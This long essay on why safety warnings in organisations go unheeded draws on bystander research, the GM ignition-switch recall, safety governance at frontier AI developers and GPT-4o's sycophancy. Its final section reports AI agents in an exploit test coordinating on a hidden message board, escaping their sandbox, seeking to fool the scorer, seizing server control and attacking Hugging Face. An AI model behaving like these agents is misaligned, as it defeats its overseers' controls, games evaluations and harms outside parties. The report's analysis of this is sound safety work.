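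Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest where an employee's colleagues got on well with the manager, and they report evidence for this. An employee can more easily believe that someone else has passed on the news if her colleagues talk to the manager every day. An approachable manager may therefore make employees less afraid to speak up and still not hear about a problem that the whole team has discussed. Managers can avoid this by asking people directly what they know and by treating repeat reports of the same fault as useful.

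The research is a limited guide to AI companies. It covers one firm, a group of students and a set of imagined choices. The controls work only if people described their own fear and pessimism accurately. The research also measures how willing each person was to speak, not whether the manager found out. As in the seizure experiment, a large group of reluctant people may still include one who reports the problem.

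### The volunteer's dilemma

Game theory gives a way to work out when someone will report a problem. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone in a group benefits if at least one member makes a personal sacrifice, in this case by reporting the problem.

If at least one person speaks, everyone gains b. Anyone who speaks also loses c, which is smaller than b. A person who speaks therefore gets b − c for certain, while a person who stays silent gets b if someone else speaks and nothing otherwise. If each of the other n − 1 people stays silent with probability q, silence is worth b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) on average.

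In a stable outcome where everyone behaves alike, the two choices must be worth the same, because otherwise everyone would prefer one of them. This gives

b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

Nobody speaks if all n people stay silent, which happens with probability

qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If speaking costs a tenth of what each person gains from a solution, the results are as follows.

| People who know | Chance that a given person stays silent | Chance that nobody speaks | Average number who speak |
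|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | almost 10% | 2.3 |

A person who knew that nobody else could report the problem would always speak, because they would lose less by speaking (c) than they would gain from having the problem reported (b). With two people, there is a small risk that both stay silent. This risk grows with the group, but it levels off quickly and never exceeds c/b. If c is a tenth of b, the chance of silence is 7.7% in a group of ten and only about two percentage points higher in a group of a thousand. Doubling c raises the chance in the group of ten to about 17%.

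Fear therefore makes diffusion of responsibility worse by raising c. Futility also makes it worse, because if management acts on reports only with probability p, pb replaces b in the formula. For ten people and the same c, the chance that nobody speaks rises from 7.7% when management always acts to 46% when it acts one time in five. If it acts one time in ten, the expected benefit of speaking only equals c, and everyone can stay silent without losing anything by it.

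The model assumes that one report is enough, and that everyone knows about the problem and how many others know. It also assumes that they all stand to gain and lose the same amounts, care only about those gains and losses, decide at the same moment and can't talk to each other. Real employees can ask each other whether anyone has told security, and some would report a danger to the public even if they would lose a lot by doing so.

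The formula describes only the outcome in which everyone behaves alike. In another stable outcome, the same person always reports the problem and everyone else stays silent. A company can bring this about by giving one person the job of reporting, provided that person sees the problem.

Experiments support only half of the theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had people play the game for money in groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer, the opposite of what the model predicts. They explained this by adding some randomness to people's choices, since a larger group is more likely to include at least one person who volunteers regardless of the calculation. The street recordings also suggest that someone is more likely to act when more people are present. The evidence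 does not support the belief that a concern known to a thousand people is less likely to reach management than one known to ten.

### When more reviewers catch fewer faults

After the attacks of September 2001, officials rushed to put more guards at American nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might produce less security. The people who review a model's safety report face a version of the same dilemma when a frontier developer responds to a missed hazard by adding another reviewer.

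Adding reviewers can let more faults through if each one reads less carefully because others are reading too. If a careful reviewer misses 10% of faults, three who work independently and just as carefully will all miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time (0.1³). But if each of the three reads less carefully and misses 50%, together they miss 12.5% (0.5³), which is more than one careful reviewer would miss.

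Sagan called this social shirking. If one careful reviewer catches 90% of faults, three less careful reviewers do worse together only if each misses more than about 46%. In the typhoon-mapping experiment by Mao and colleagues, people in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone. If each reviewer's success rate fell by the same proportion, from 90% to 63%, three reviewers together would miss about 5% of faults. They would waste a lot of effort but still catch more than one careful reviewer. Success may not fall in proportion to effort, though, since a bored reviewer who signs a form without reading it catches nothing.

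A second problem, common-mode error, arises when one cause makes all the backups fail together. For example, three reviewers of a safety report might all rely on the same AI-written summary. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, and half of those are faults that no reviewer can find because the summary leaves them out, then together they miss slightly more than 5%. That is about fifty times as many as three equally careful reviewers would miss if their errors were independent.

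Sagan's third problem is overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they believe a backup will protect them. NASA's managers did something like this in 1985 when they cited "redundancy" as a reason to accept burnt seals.

There is limited evidence about how often these effects occur. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that an effect follows from plausible assumptions, but not that real guards behave that way. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, cites interviews suggesting that the increase in security after 2001 had harmful side effects at some American plants. But he adds, as Sagan had acknowledged, that the arguments only show a need to think carefully about the number of guards.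 Adding more could still make a plant much safer.

A developer could measure shirking directly by putting known errors into some safety reports and comparing how many a reviewer finds when working alone with how many the same reviewer finds as one of three. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures and counting how many the screeners catch.

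### Fear of speaking up

An employee who feels fully responsible for reporting a problem may still be afraid to report it. Amy Edmondson, an organisational researcher at Harvard, uses the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning the boss, without suffering for it.

Edmondson became interested in the subject partly because of an unexpected result in a study she published in 1996. She compared medication errors in eight hospital units and expected the better-run teams to make fewer. Instead, units whose nurses rated their leadership and working relationships more highly had higher recorded error rates. Edmondson concluded that the good teams were probably more willing to report errors, not more likely to make them. A researcher who observed the units without knowing their error rates ranked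 them by openness, and his ranking closely matched the number of errors recorded.

If one unit makes 10 errors and reports 8, while another makes 20 and reports 4, the first looks twice as dangerous even though it makes half as many errors. Similarly, a frontier developer that logs 200 safety concerns a year may be safer than a rival that logs 20. Executives who set a target for reducing the number of concerns could easily get fewer reports without fewer problems.

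Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each had actually made. Edmondson's 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company found that members of psychologically safe teams were more likely to ask for help and discuss mistakes, and that their teams performed better. These findings were also correlations, so success may have made some teams feel safe.

Fear can also come from outside the team. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people, most of them software engineers, about ethical concerns they had had at work, and interviewed 21 of them. Many worried about money. One said that people with dependants or medical conditions can persuade themselves they have no choice, and that Indian engineers on American H-1B visas who lose their jobs must often find another very quickly or leave the country. Some feared bad references. One interviewee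 said a director in the aid sector had told him that the sector was small and that his career in it was more or less over.

Some people were severely distressed even before anyone retaliated against them. One engineer was so upset by what his employer wanted him to do that he vomited in the parking lot before going in to work.

Several people told Widder and colleagues that a friendly boss had made it harder to raise a concern, and one found it easier to object after he began working remotely and cared less about his manager's opinion. Even where everyone gets on well, psychological safety therefore requires people to believe that they can disagree with a manager they like.

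High pay gives staff at frontier developers more to lose, although having more money than most people should also make it easier for them to risk their jobs. In IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), the founder of a tax software company says that people who earn seven figures will ignore a lot. The article also describes a 2024 survey of 421 developers, more than half of whom had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Almost three-quarters said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms. The survey's designers thought that resisting such work could be "career-limiting", but some developers who would build the feature may have seen nothing wrong with it.

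### Expecting nothing to change

Widder and colleagues argue that research, teaching and practical tools in technology ethics concentrate too much on helping engineers spot ethical problems. Their participants had already spotted the problems but lacked the power to get them fixed.

How much power they had depended on what a solution would cost the company. Widder and colleagues arrange the concerns by how much of the business each one questions:

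| What the concern was about | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | Wrong data in a safety simulation for construction cranes | The company welcomed the report and investigated |
| A feature | An app that tracked where employees were, on their own phones | The manager agreed it was a problem but rejected a solution as too much work |
| A whole product | A model to find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt | No technical change could resolve it |
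| The business itself | Payday lending | The engineer decided that raising it was pointless |

The same pattern probably holds at frontier developers. An engineer who reports a bug in a safety filter helps the company do what it already wants to do. One who thinks a flagship model needs two more months of testing is asking the company to give up revenue and perhaps its lead. A researcher who thinks the company should not be building such models at all has, like the engineer at the payday lender, hardly anyone inside to complain to. If so, employees will find it easiest to raise concerns the company can address without giving up much, and managers who hear many such concerns may conclude that their staff tell them everything.

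People also learn to stay quiet when speaking up fails. One engineer noticed that rounding errors in location data would wrongly deny some homeowners flood insurance, and suggested that the software flag borderline cases for review. The client told him she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him, and he resigned. In later jobs he tried not to get too involved, so he could leave easily if asked to do something unethical. Both fear and futility were involved, and it is hard to say which silenced him.

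Some people did succeed. One refused to help rush out an update to hospital software because it could endanger patients, and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Another was worried about software that could identify people from their faces, and persuaded his managers to build something that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. He argued that the team was too short-staffed for the harder project, so his managers never had to consider the ethical objection.

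The study can't show how common any of this is. Participants chose to take part because they had had concerns, and some recruiting took place in online groups about software ethics. Only one interviewee worked at a very large technology company at the time. Most participants had also told somebody about their concern, so the study is better evidence of what happens after people speak up than of how many stay silent.

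### Which reason has the best evidence in AI companies

Diffusion of responsibility has the best experimental support of the three reasons, but there is almost no direct evidence of it at AI companies, perhaps partly because it is hard to detect by asking people. Darley and Latané's participants knew that others were listening but said that this had not affected what they did, although the results show that it had. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders who raise concerns, has invited staff at six large AI developers to take an anonymous survey on what stops them from speaking up. The survey could reveal a good deal about fear and futility but still fail to detect diffusion of responsibility.

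A company's own records would be more informative. Some automatic alerts go to one named engineer and others to a channel that forty people read. If the company randomly assigned similar alerts to the two routes, it could compare how often and how quickly someone responded.

There is some direct evidence of fear. In *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, AIWI reports that AI employees suspect a report would be ineffective or would make their working lives harder. One insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A rule against firing people who speak up would not protect them from, for example, being left out of the next interesting project. But the appeal offers individual quotations and gives no figure for how many employees feel this way. Dismissals can frighten people too, and OpenAI's firing of three safety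 researchers in October 2026 may have done so, although the company said the firings had nothing to do with speaking out.

People also stay silent because they doubt there is a problem at all. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* describes AIWI's research, in which about half of the AI insiders surveyed were not confident they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. Most did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. In the seizure experiment, too, 26 of the 65 people who filled in a checklist afterwards said they hadn't known exactly what was happening. This doubt may silence more people at AI companies than any of the other three reasons, because a model's strange behaviour is much harder to interpret than a man choking. Addressing it requires a different remedy, such as an expert whom staff can ask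 without making a formal report.

Futility is the reason for silence with the strongest direct evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed senior executives months earlier to say that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. According to the report, which drew on the messages, the executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures. Alex Turner likewise argued without success for months at Google DeepMind before he resigned.

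The people in these cases spoke up, as did those in AIWI's collection of whistleblower cases from AI and other technology companies. In most of AIWI's cases, the person first raised the concern internally and went outside the company only after that failed. Because both sets of cases leave out people who stayed silent, they can't show why those people did.

Not every missed warning involves silence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by OpenAI's agents in June 2026, on-call staff looked into it and decided that the test did not need to stop. Their decision rested on how serious they judged the activity to be, and courage or a better reporting channel would not necessarily have changed that judgement.

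The evidence for futility therefore shows that some warnings at AI companies have had no effect, but not how many later warnings this discouraged. It probably discouraged some, since an OpenAI employee who heard what the executives had told those two colleagues would have had good reason to think that another email about monitoring was a waste of time.

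## Who owns a safety decision

A warning can also fail because nobody who receives it has the job of deciding what to do about it. Everyone who reads it may agree that it is serious, add a helpful comment and go back to their own work, and the team may still release the model on the planned date.

### Four questions about ownership

Saying that a team "owns" a safety problem is less clear than saying who must investigate it, who gives advice, who decides what to do, and who can overrule that decision. The person who decides has a decision right, which is recognised authority to make a particular choice, not just to comment on it.

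Suppose a frontier developer is about to release a coding agent. A tester finds that in about one session in 200, the agent copies a customer's passwords into its notes, where other programs can read them. She describes the problem in a shared document. The security team replies that this isn't a breach because no outsider has got in, and suggests shorter notes. The lawyers suggest a warning in the terms of service. The alignment team wants two weeks to find the cause. The product team says two weeks would be expensive and asks whether security is comfortable with the risk. Security says it would defer to alignment. By Friday, eleven people have written 60 comments, nearly all sensible. The agent is released on Monday anyway, because the release didn't need approval from anyone in the document.

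The tester investigated and ten people advised, but nobody decided. The agent was released because release was the default, and only someone with the right to decide could have stopped it. If the company had required a named person to sign for every release, the same eleven people with the same opinions would have caused a delay. A company therefore needs to specify what happens when nobody decides, as well as who should decide.

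### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors (GM) had this problem for years with a cheap part, the ignition switch in some of its small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion. The switch turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine on the road. The driver then lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. When GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, it knew of 13 deaths. Its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124.

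GM's board asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. Valukas (2014) summarized the findings for the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, the source for most of the events below.

| Year | What happened | Who was dealing with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | GM approved a switch far below its own specification | One engineer |
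| 2004–2005 | Engineers knew that the switch could stall a moving car, but did not regard this as a safety problem | Several committees |
| 2006 | GM began using a stronger switch under the old part number, which misled later investigators | The same engineer |
| 2007 | Staff began to notice airbags that had failed to open | An investigator who kept a chart of the crashes |
| 2011 | Outside lawyers warned that GM might have to pay punitive damages | Investigators and lawyers, without urgency |
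| 2013 | An expert working for a victim's family took two switches apart and found the change | GM staff, who took ten more months to recall the cars |

The committees had expertise. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes two of them, CPIT and VAPIR, which considered changes to cars already in production. VAPIR brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the car so that someone would notice if a fault in one system affected another. In March 2005 it received a presentation with two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch, and nobody connected the stalls with the airbags.

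That May, engineers planned an insert for the key, then a redesigned key, and eventually a stronger switch. A dispute with a supplier delayed the redesigned key until 2009. Valukas could tell Congress only that the committees would have been responsible for carrying out the plan, and that they "didn't do what they said they were going to do". Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes a passage in which he wrote that the switch had gone through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not work out who had made the decisions.

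GM's staff had names for the habits behind this. Mary Barra, the chief executive, told Valukas about the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting nods at a plan but nobody intends to carry it out. Another witness described the "GM salute", in which people cross their arms and point at others to show that someone else is responsible.

Members of Congress questioned Barra and Valukas in June 2014, and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016) contains the transcript. One exchange concerned a 2007 meeting at which federal safety officials mentioned the airbag failures. GM's product investigators, whose job was to find the cause of such problems, declined to pursue them. A man attached to the legal department gathered information about the crashes until 2009, and according to Valukas, nothing else was happening during that time. GM could truthfully have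 told the officials that someone was working on the problem, but that person was only tracking it and had no authority to order a recall.

GM's accounting also discouraged people from taking ownership. Managers responsible for one car had to bear the cost of any change they proposed, including its cost to other cars that used the same part. Suppose a better switch costs a dollar more and goes into four models, each selling 200,000 cars a year. The manager who proposes it takes on $800,000 a year in extra cost, only $200,000 of it for their own car. A manager who waits for someone else to propose it pays at most $200,000.

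Missing ownership explains only part of the delay. In 2004 and 2005 the engineers thought a stall was an inconvenience, so they asked whether each solution was worth the money. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes Valukas's view that cost would not have mattered if GM had classified the problem properly. A single owner with the same mistaken belief might well have made the same choice faster. Ownership matters more after 2007, when GM knew people were dying in crashes where the airbags had not opened and still passed the investigation around.

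The original approval of the switch is also a warning against fixing the recall's problem, that many people checked and nobody decided, by simply putting one person in charge. One engineer made the decisions about the switch in 2002 and again in 2006, and nobody checked him. According to Valukas, he told none of his colleagues that the first switch was below specification.

In its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014), the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, complained that Valukas had left out material showing that GM's top managers did consider stalling a safety defect, and called his report in effect a corporate defence. Representative Diana DeGette pointed out that in 2004 GM had recalled about 15,000 other vehicles for stalling. If the critics are right, some senior people could have recognised the danger and left it alone, which would be worse than nobody owning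 the decision. Valukas replied that his job was to establish the facts and the board's was to judge people. GM was paying him, but he had given Congress plenty of material that embarrassed the company.

### Who decides at three AI developers

Frontier developers have at least written down who makes their biggest safety decisions. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Company leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May 2026 to show how it meets new laws, but said the earlier one was still the foundation.

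Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who looks after its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and whose purpose includes choosing much of the board. Anthropic's entry in the table is based on version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026 with a version built around regular risk reports. Google DeepMind's entry is based on the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which the company revised that September.

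| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group, after reviewing reports on the model's abilities and safeguards | Staff who write the reports, with comments from internal and outside experts | Staff who test the model and draw up a response plan |
| Who decides | The chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more of three councils, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google |
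| Who can overrule | The board | The board, which hears of the decision before release, as does the trust | Not stated |
| What happens in disagreement | Leadership can reject the group's advice, and the board can reverse leadership | No stated way to settle a dispute between the two | No stated order among the councils |

OpenAI's arrangement most clearly identifies who decides, but that person, the chief executive, is also under the most pressure to release. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the advisory group judges how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place. The chief executive can release the model despite that judgement, so the group's influence depends on whether the board finds out and is willing to act. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the board's safety committee could delay a launch.

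Anthropic's rule seems to require two people to agree to a release, so the officer could block one. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. He understands the models and has the standing to argue with the chief executive, but he also has a large personal stake in the success of the research he would be delaying.

Google DeepMind's framework is the hardest to apply to a particular case. Its examples of bodies that could approve a plan are the DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" a Google council on trust and compliance. An employee who thinks a plan is inadequate can't tell from this whose approval counts, or whether a second council could reopen the first one's decision. Google may have internal rules that cover both points.

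In all three companies, the people with the power to overrule can use it well only if the necessary information reaches them. GM's chief executives could have ordered a recall at any time that decade, but Valukas found that they did not know about the defect. Barra testified that she first heard of the switch problem on 31 January 2014.

### Uneasy testers and satisfied users

A concern can also fall outside these formal procedures. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

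The following week, OpenAI published a review of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Its staff had combined several changes that each looked useful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, automated tests of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. They were worried about its tone, but none identified the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for it. The company chose to rely on the favourable results over the staff's impressions, which it called the wrong decision in its review.

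The numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, because people tend to like being flattered. Suppose that after hearing from the testers, OpenAI had thought there was a 30% chance that the model was too eager to please. Suppose also that users would prefer the update 90% of the time if it was, and 60% of the time if it wasn't. Then the news that users preferred it should have raised the 30% to

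(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%.

These figures are invented, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on them. If a flattering model is especially likely to pass a trial, a pass can't reassure anyone who suspects flattery.

The testers in this case were advisers who could say that something felt wrong but could not delay the update while someone investigated. The Safety Advisory Group would not normally have helped, because the Preparedness Framework deals with severe harms such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, not an irritating or unhealthy tone. The review says that "we" decided to launch, but it doesn't name the person or committee who weighed the testers' doubts, so an outsider can't tell whether the decision-maker had heard those doubts in full.

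OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence was people's impressions and the metrics looked good. This gives testers' advice more power than it had before. But OpenAI did not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to judge how unreasonable the April decision was at the time.

### One safety team or many

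Developers also disagree about whether the people who investigate safety problems should work together in a central team or each join the product or research team whose work they examine.

OpenAI created Preparedness as a central team and, in the first version of its framework, gave it the job of testing models for catastrophic risks, forecasting new ones and reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams took over its subjects, with one person responsible for biological risk and another for cyber risk. Nobody seemed to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, moved to work on AI that improves itself.

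OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. A spokesperson told TNW that the company had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Both sides agree that different people are now in charge of different risks, but disagree about whether they still form a team.

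The reported reason for the change was efficiency (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). TNW adds that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to drop "side quests". Critics saw a pattern, since OpenAI had already dissolved its superalignment and AGI readiness teams, which also worked on safety. Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team before leaving in 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was neglecting safety in favour of shiny products. In July, OpenAI had also merged safety with research under a new vice president as its previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

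There is a reasonable case for spreading safety work across engineering teams. Specialists who work alongside engineers hear about a change while it is still easy to alter, whereas a central team may learn about it from a finished report. A central team can also make other people less careful. The AI workers Widder and Nafus interviewed tended to see preventing harm as someone else's job, and having a department with "preparedness" in its name makes that belief easier to hold. TNW notes that many security organisations have moved their experts into engineering teams for such reasons.

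The arguments for a central team are that it is more independent and that some risks span several subjects. A biologist whose manager is trying to ship a model will find it harder to ask for another month than one whose manager is judged on safety. An agent that breaks out of a test environment may hack, deceive a monitor and copy its own code, so three specialists in three teams could each see only part of the problem. A central team would have the job of putting those parts together, though it might still fail, as GM's VAPIR committee showed.

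Most of this disagreement concerns who investigates. On paper, the Preparedness team only did the research, the Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, and the leadership decided. Nothing in the reports suggests that this changed. TNW, however, writes that under the old structure a named team owned the decision about whether a model had reached a critical threshold. A developer could spread its investigators across twenty teams and still have a single, identifiable decider, or it could have a large central safety team with no power to delay anything.

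Later events are consistent with either view. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, and it slowed the model's development. The process evidently still worked well enough to slow a valuable model within weeks of the reorganisation. But OpenAI did not say who made the decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new safety leaders pressed for it or executives acted because the attack on Hugging Face had just embarrassed them.

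The head of safety's reporting line matters more than whether the investigators share an office. If Jain can take a disagreement straight to the board committee, spreading the specialists out reduces independence only slightly. If she has to go through the executive whose research she wants to delay, that executive can settle the question before the board hears about it.

### Rules for allocating responsibility

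The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to decide in advance who owns safety decisions. The code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories to its safety chapter promise to assign responsibility for overseeing how the company handles severe risks, owning and managing those risks, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and giving independent assurance that the whole arrangement works.

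The code also describes one way to meet this promise, though companies may comply in other ways. A board committee provides oversight, the executives in charge of research and products own the risks their work creates, a chief risk officer monitors them, and internal auditors provide assurance. Under this arrangement, the chief risk officer must not also run research or product development, so a chief science officer could not hold both roles.

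This duty would have forced GM to write down whether its chief engineer, its product investigators or its lawyers owned the airbag failures. It would help less with the coding agent with the passwords, because a company can assign cyber risk to its head of research and still leave eleven people unsure who decides whether to release this agent on Monday. The duty works best if staff can trace it down to individual decisions, for example through a rule that any written safety concern about a release must name the person who will decide on it and the deadline for deciding.

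The code's example resembles a scheme that banks call the three lines of defence. The people who run the business manage its risks, a separate risk department checks their work, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett proposed the scheme for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, mainly to keep risks from going unmanaged because each team assumes another is handling them.

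Banks had three lines of defence before the 2008 financial crisis, and these did not protect them. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the three lines had given banks a false sense of security. Responsibilities had blurred between the lines, and the traders who earned the money had more status than the staff meant to restrain them. A frontier AI developer has a similar imbalance in status if its best-known researchers build models while its risk staff write memos about them.

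Internal auditors have an advantage over the first two lines because they don't need to win an argument about a particular launch. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett suggests that they could find weak practices and give the board a more accurate picture than managers do. He also warns that auditors slow work down, may be influenced by senior managers, and can only find what they are competent to recognise. He relies on experience in other industries because AI companies have hardly tried internal audit.

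Auditing who owns safety decisions would take little technical skill. The auditor could pick 20 safety concerns from the past three months and, for each one, ask four of the people involved, separately, who had the authority to decide it. The auditor would then count how often all four gave the same name. At GM in 2008, an auditor who asked who could order a recall over the airbag failures would probably have heard several answers. A developer whose staff agree on 19 of the 20 concerns has little reason to worry about unclear ownership, whatever its organisation chart looks like.

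### What happened when Britain named its bankers

The same parliamentary commission found that top bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". Its proposals led to the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to British banks since March 2016. Each bank must give specified responsibilities to named senior people, whom the regulators have to approve. Each person has a written statement of their responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how the statements fit together, so that no important responsibility is left unassigned.

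If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but only if they show that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken. An early plan would have made managers prove their innocence, but the government dropped it before the regime began.

In December 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, published an evaluation in which about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved people's behaviour. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator about its own policy. The regime also began across the whole industry at once, so there was no similar group of British banks outside it for comparison. Its drawbacks are easier to see. Firms complain about slow approvals and paperwork, and in July 2025 the government proposed to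 lighten the regime.

A failure at the bank TSB shows how the rules work on a large technical project. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, which failed, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. In 2023 the regulator fined Carlos Abarca, who had been TSB's chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not made sure that TSB checked a supplier's claim to be ready to run the system. He was not personally at fault for the software, but it was his job to question the assurance he relied on. A release committee might rely on a one-page summary of its model's tests in the same way.

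Much of this would also work at a frontier developer. The statement of responsibilities would be especially useful where people change jobs quickly. British banks must also take reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information the job requires, including information about unfinished problems. OpenAI's Preparedness team had a leader for about five months before his work moved to others, and without such a handover, the concerns he was still considering could easily have been lost. The threat of a penalty would work less well, because a bank regulator can compare a manager's conduct with decades of established practice, while experts still disagree about how a reasonable person would respond to a model that behaves oddly in one test in a thousand.

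### Does a named owner become a scapegoat?

A company could use a named owner to protect everyone else. It could appoint a head of model safety, give her no budget and no power to delay a launch, and dismiss her when something goes wrong. Even if she had some power, she would take the blame for a harmful release while her colleagues got the credit for a successful one. The TSB case gives this objection some support. The bank's board had approved the move to the new system, yet Abarca was the only individual the regulators fined.

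But leaving ownership vague doesn't protect people from this. GM had no clear owner for the defect, and 15 employees left the company after the scandal. At the hearing, Representative Jan Schakowsky argued that the problem went deeper than "one rogue engineer", and DeGette said she had heard that the dismissals had made GM's remaining staff more afraid for their jobs. When nobody knows beforehand who is responsible, senior managers can decide afterwards whom to blame. An engineer with a written statement of her duties can at least show what she wasn't responsible for.

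The objection is about responsibility without authority, and a company can check for that before it appoints anyone. The owner of a release decision should be able to delay the release without first persuading the people who want it. She needs the full test results as well as the summary, enough staff to check them, and a way to reach the board without going through the head of product. If the company won't grant these, it should name the chief executive as the owner, because the chief executive would be making the decision in practice.

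An owner with real power may misuse it by being too cautious. If she will be punished for a harmful release but not for a needless delay, she has a reason to delay everything. Her colleagues will then start looking for ways around her. The chief executive therefore needs the power to overrule her, but should have to do it in writing, with reasons, and send a copy to the board. The written record makes it harder to blame the owner for a decision she opposed, and having to sign it will probably make the chief executive read the test results before overruling her.

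## What OpenAI staff noticed before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's longest pause in testing during that time lasted about two days, so that engineers could repair a server. This is the most detailed case from an AI developer of people noticing a hazard in time and still not preventing the harm, mainly because OpenAI published a long technical report on it that August.

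The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and left notes for one another on a shared server that OpenAI had set up for downloading software. The notes grew into a message board where agents swapped tricks for reaching the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board in the week of the attack, of which about 700 took part. The agents mostly hoped to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

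### Who saw what

An earlier version of the board had appeared in May, while OpenAI was still training the model that later led the attack. The people who came across the agents' activity between May and 20 July each saw a different part of it.

| Date | Who noticed | What they found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI reports no response |
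| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff, after a security alert | Agents in an ExploitGym run using the board and probing the network | Advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders, after the server failed | An unauthorised user with administrator-level control of the server | Repaired the server; tests resumed on 7 July |
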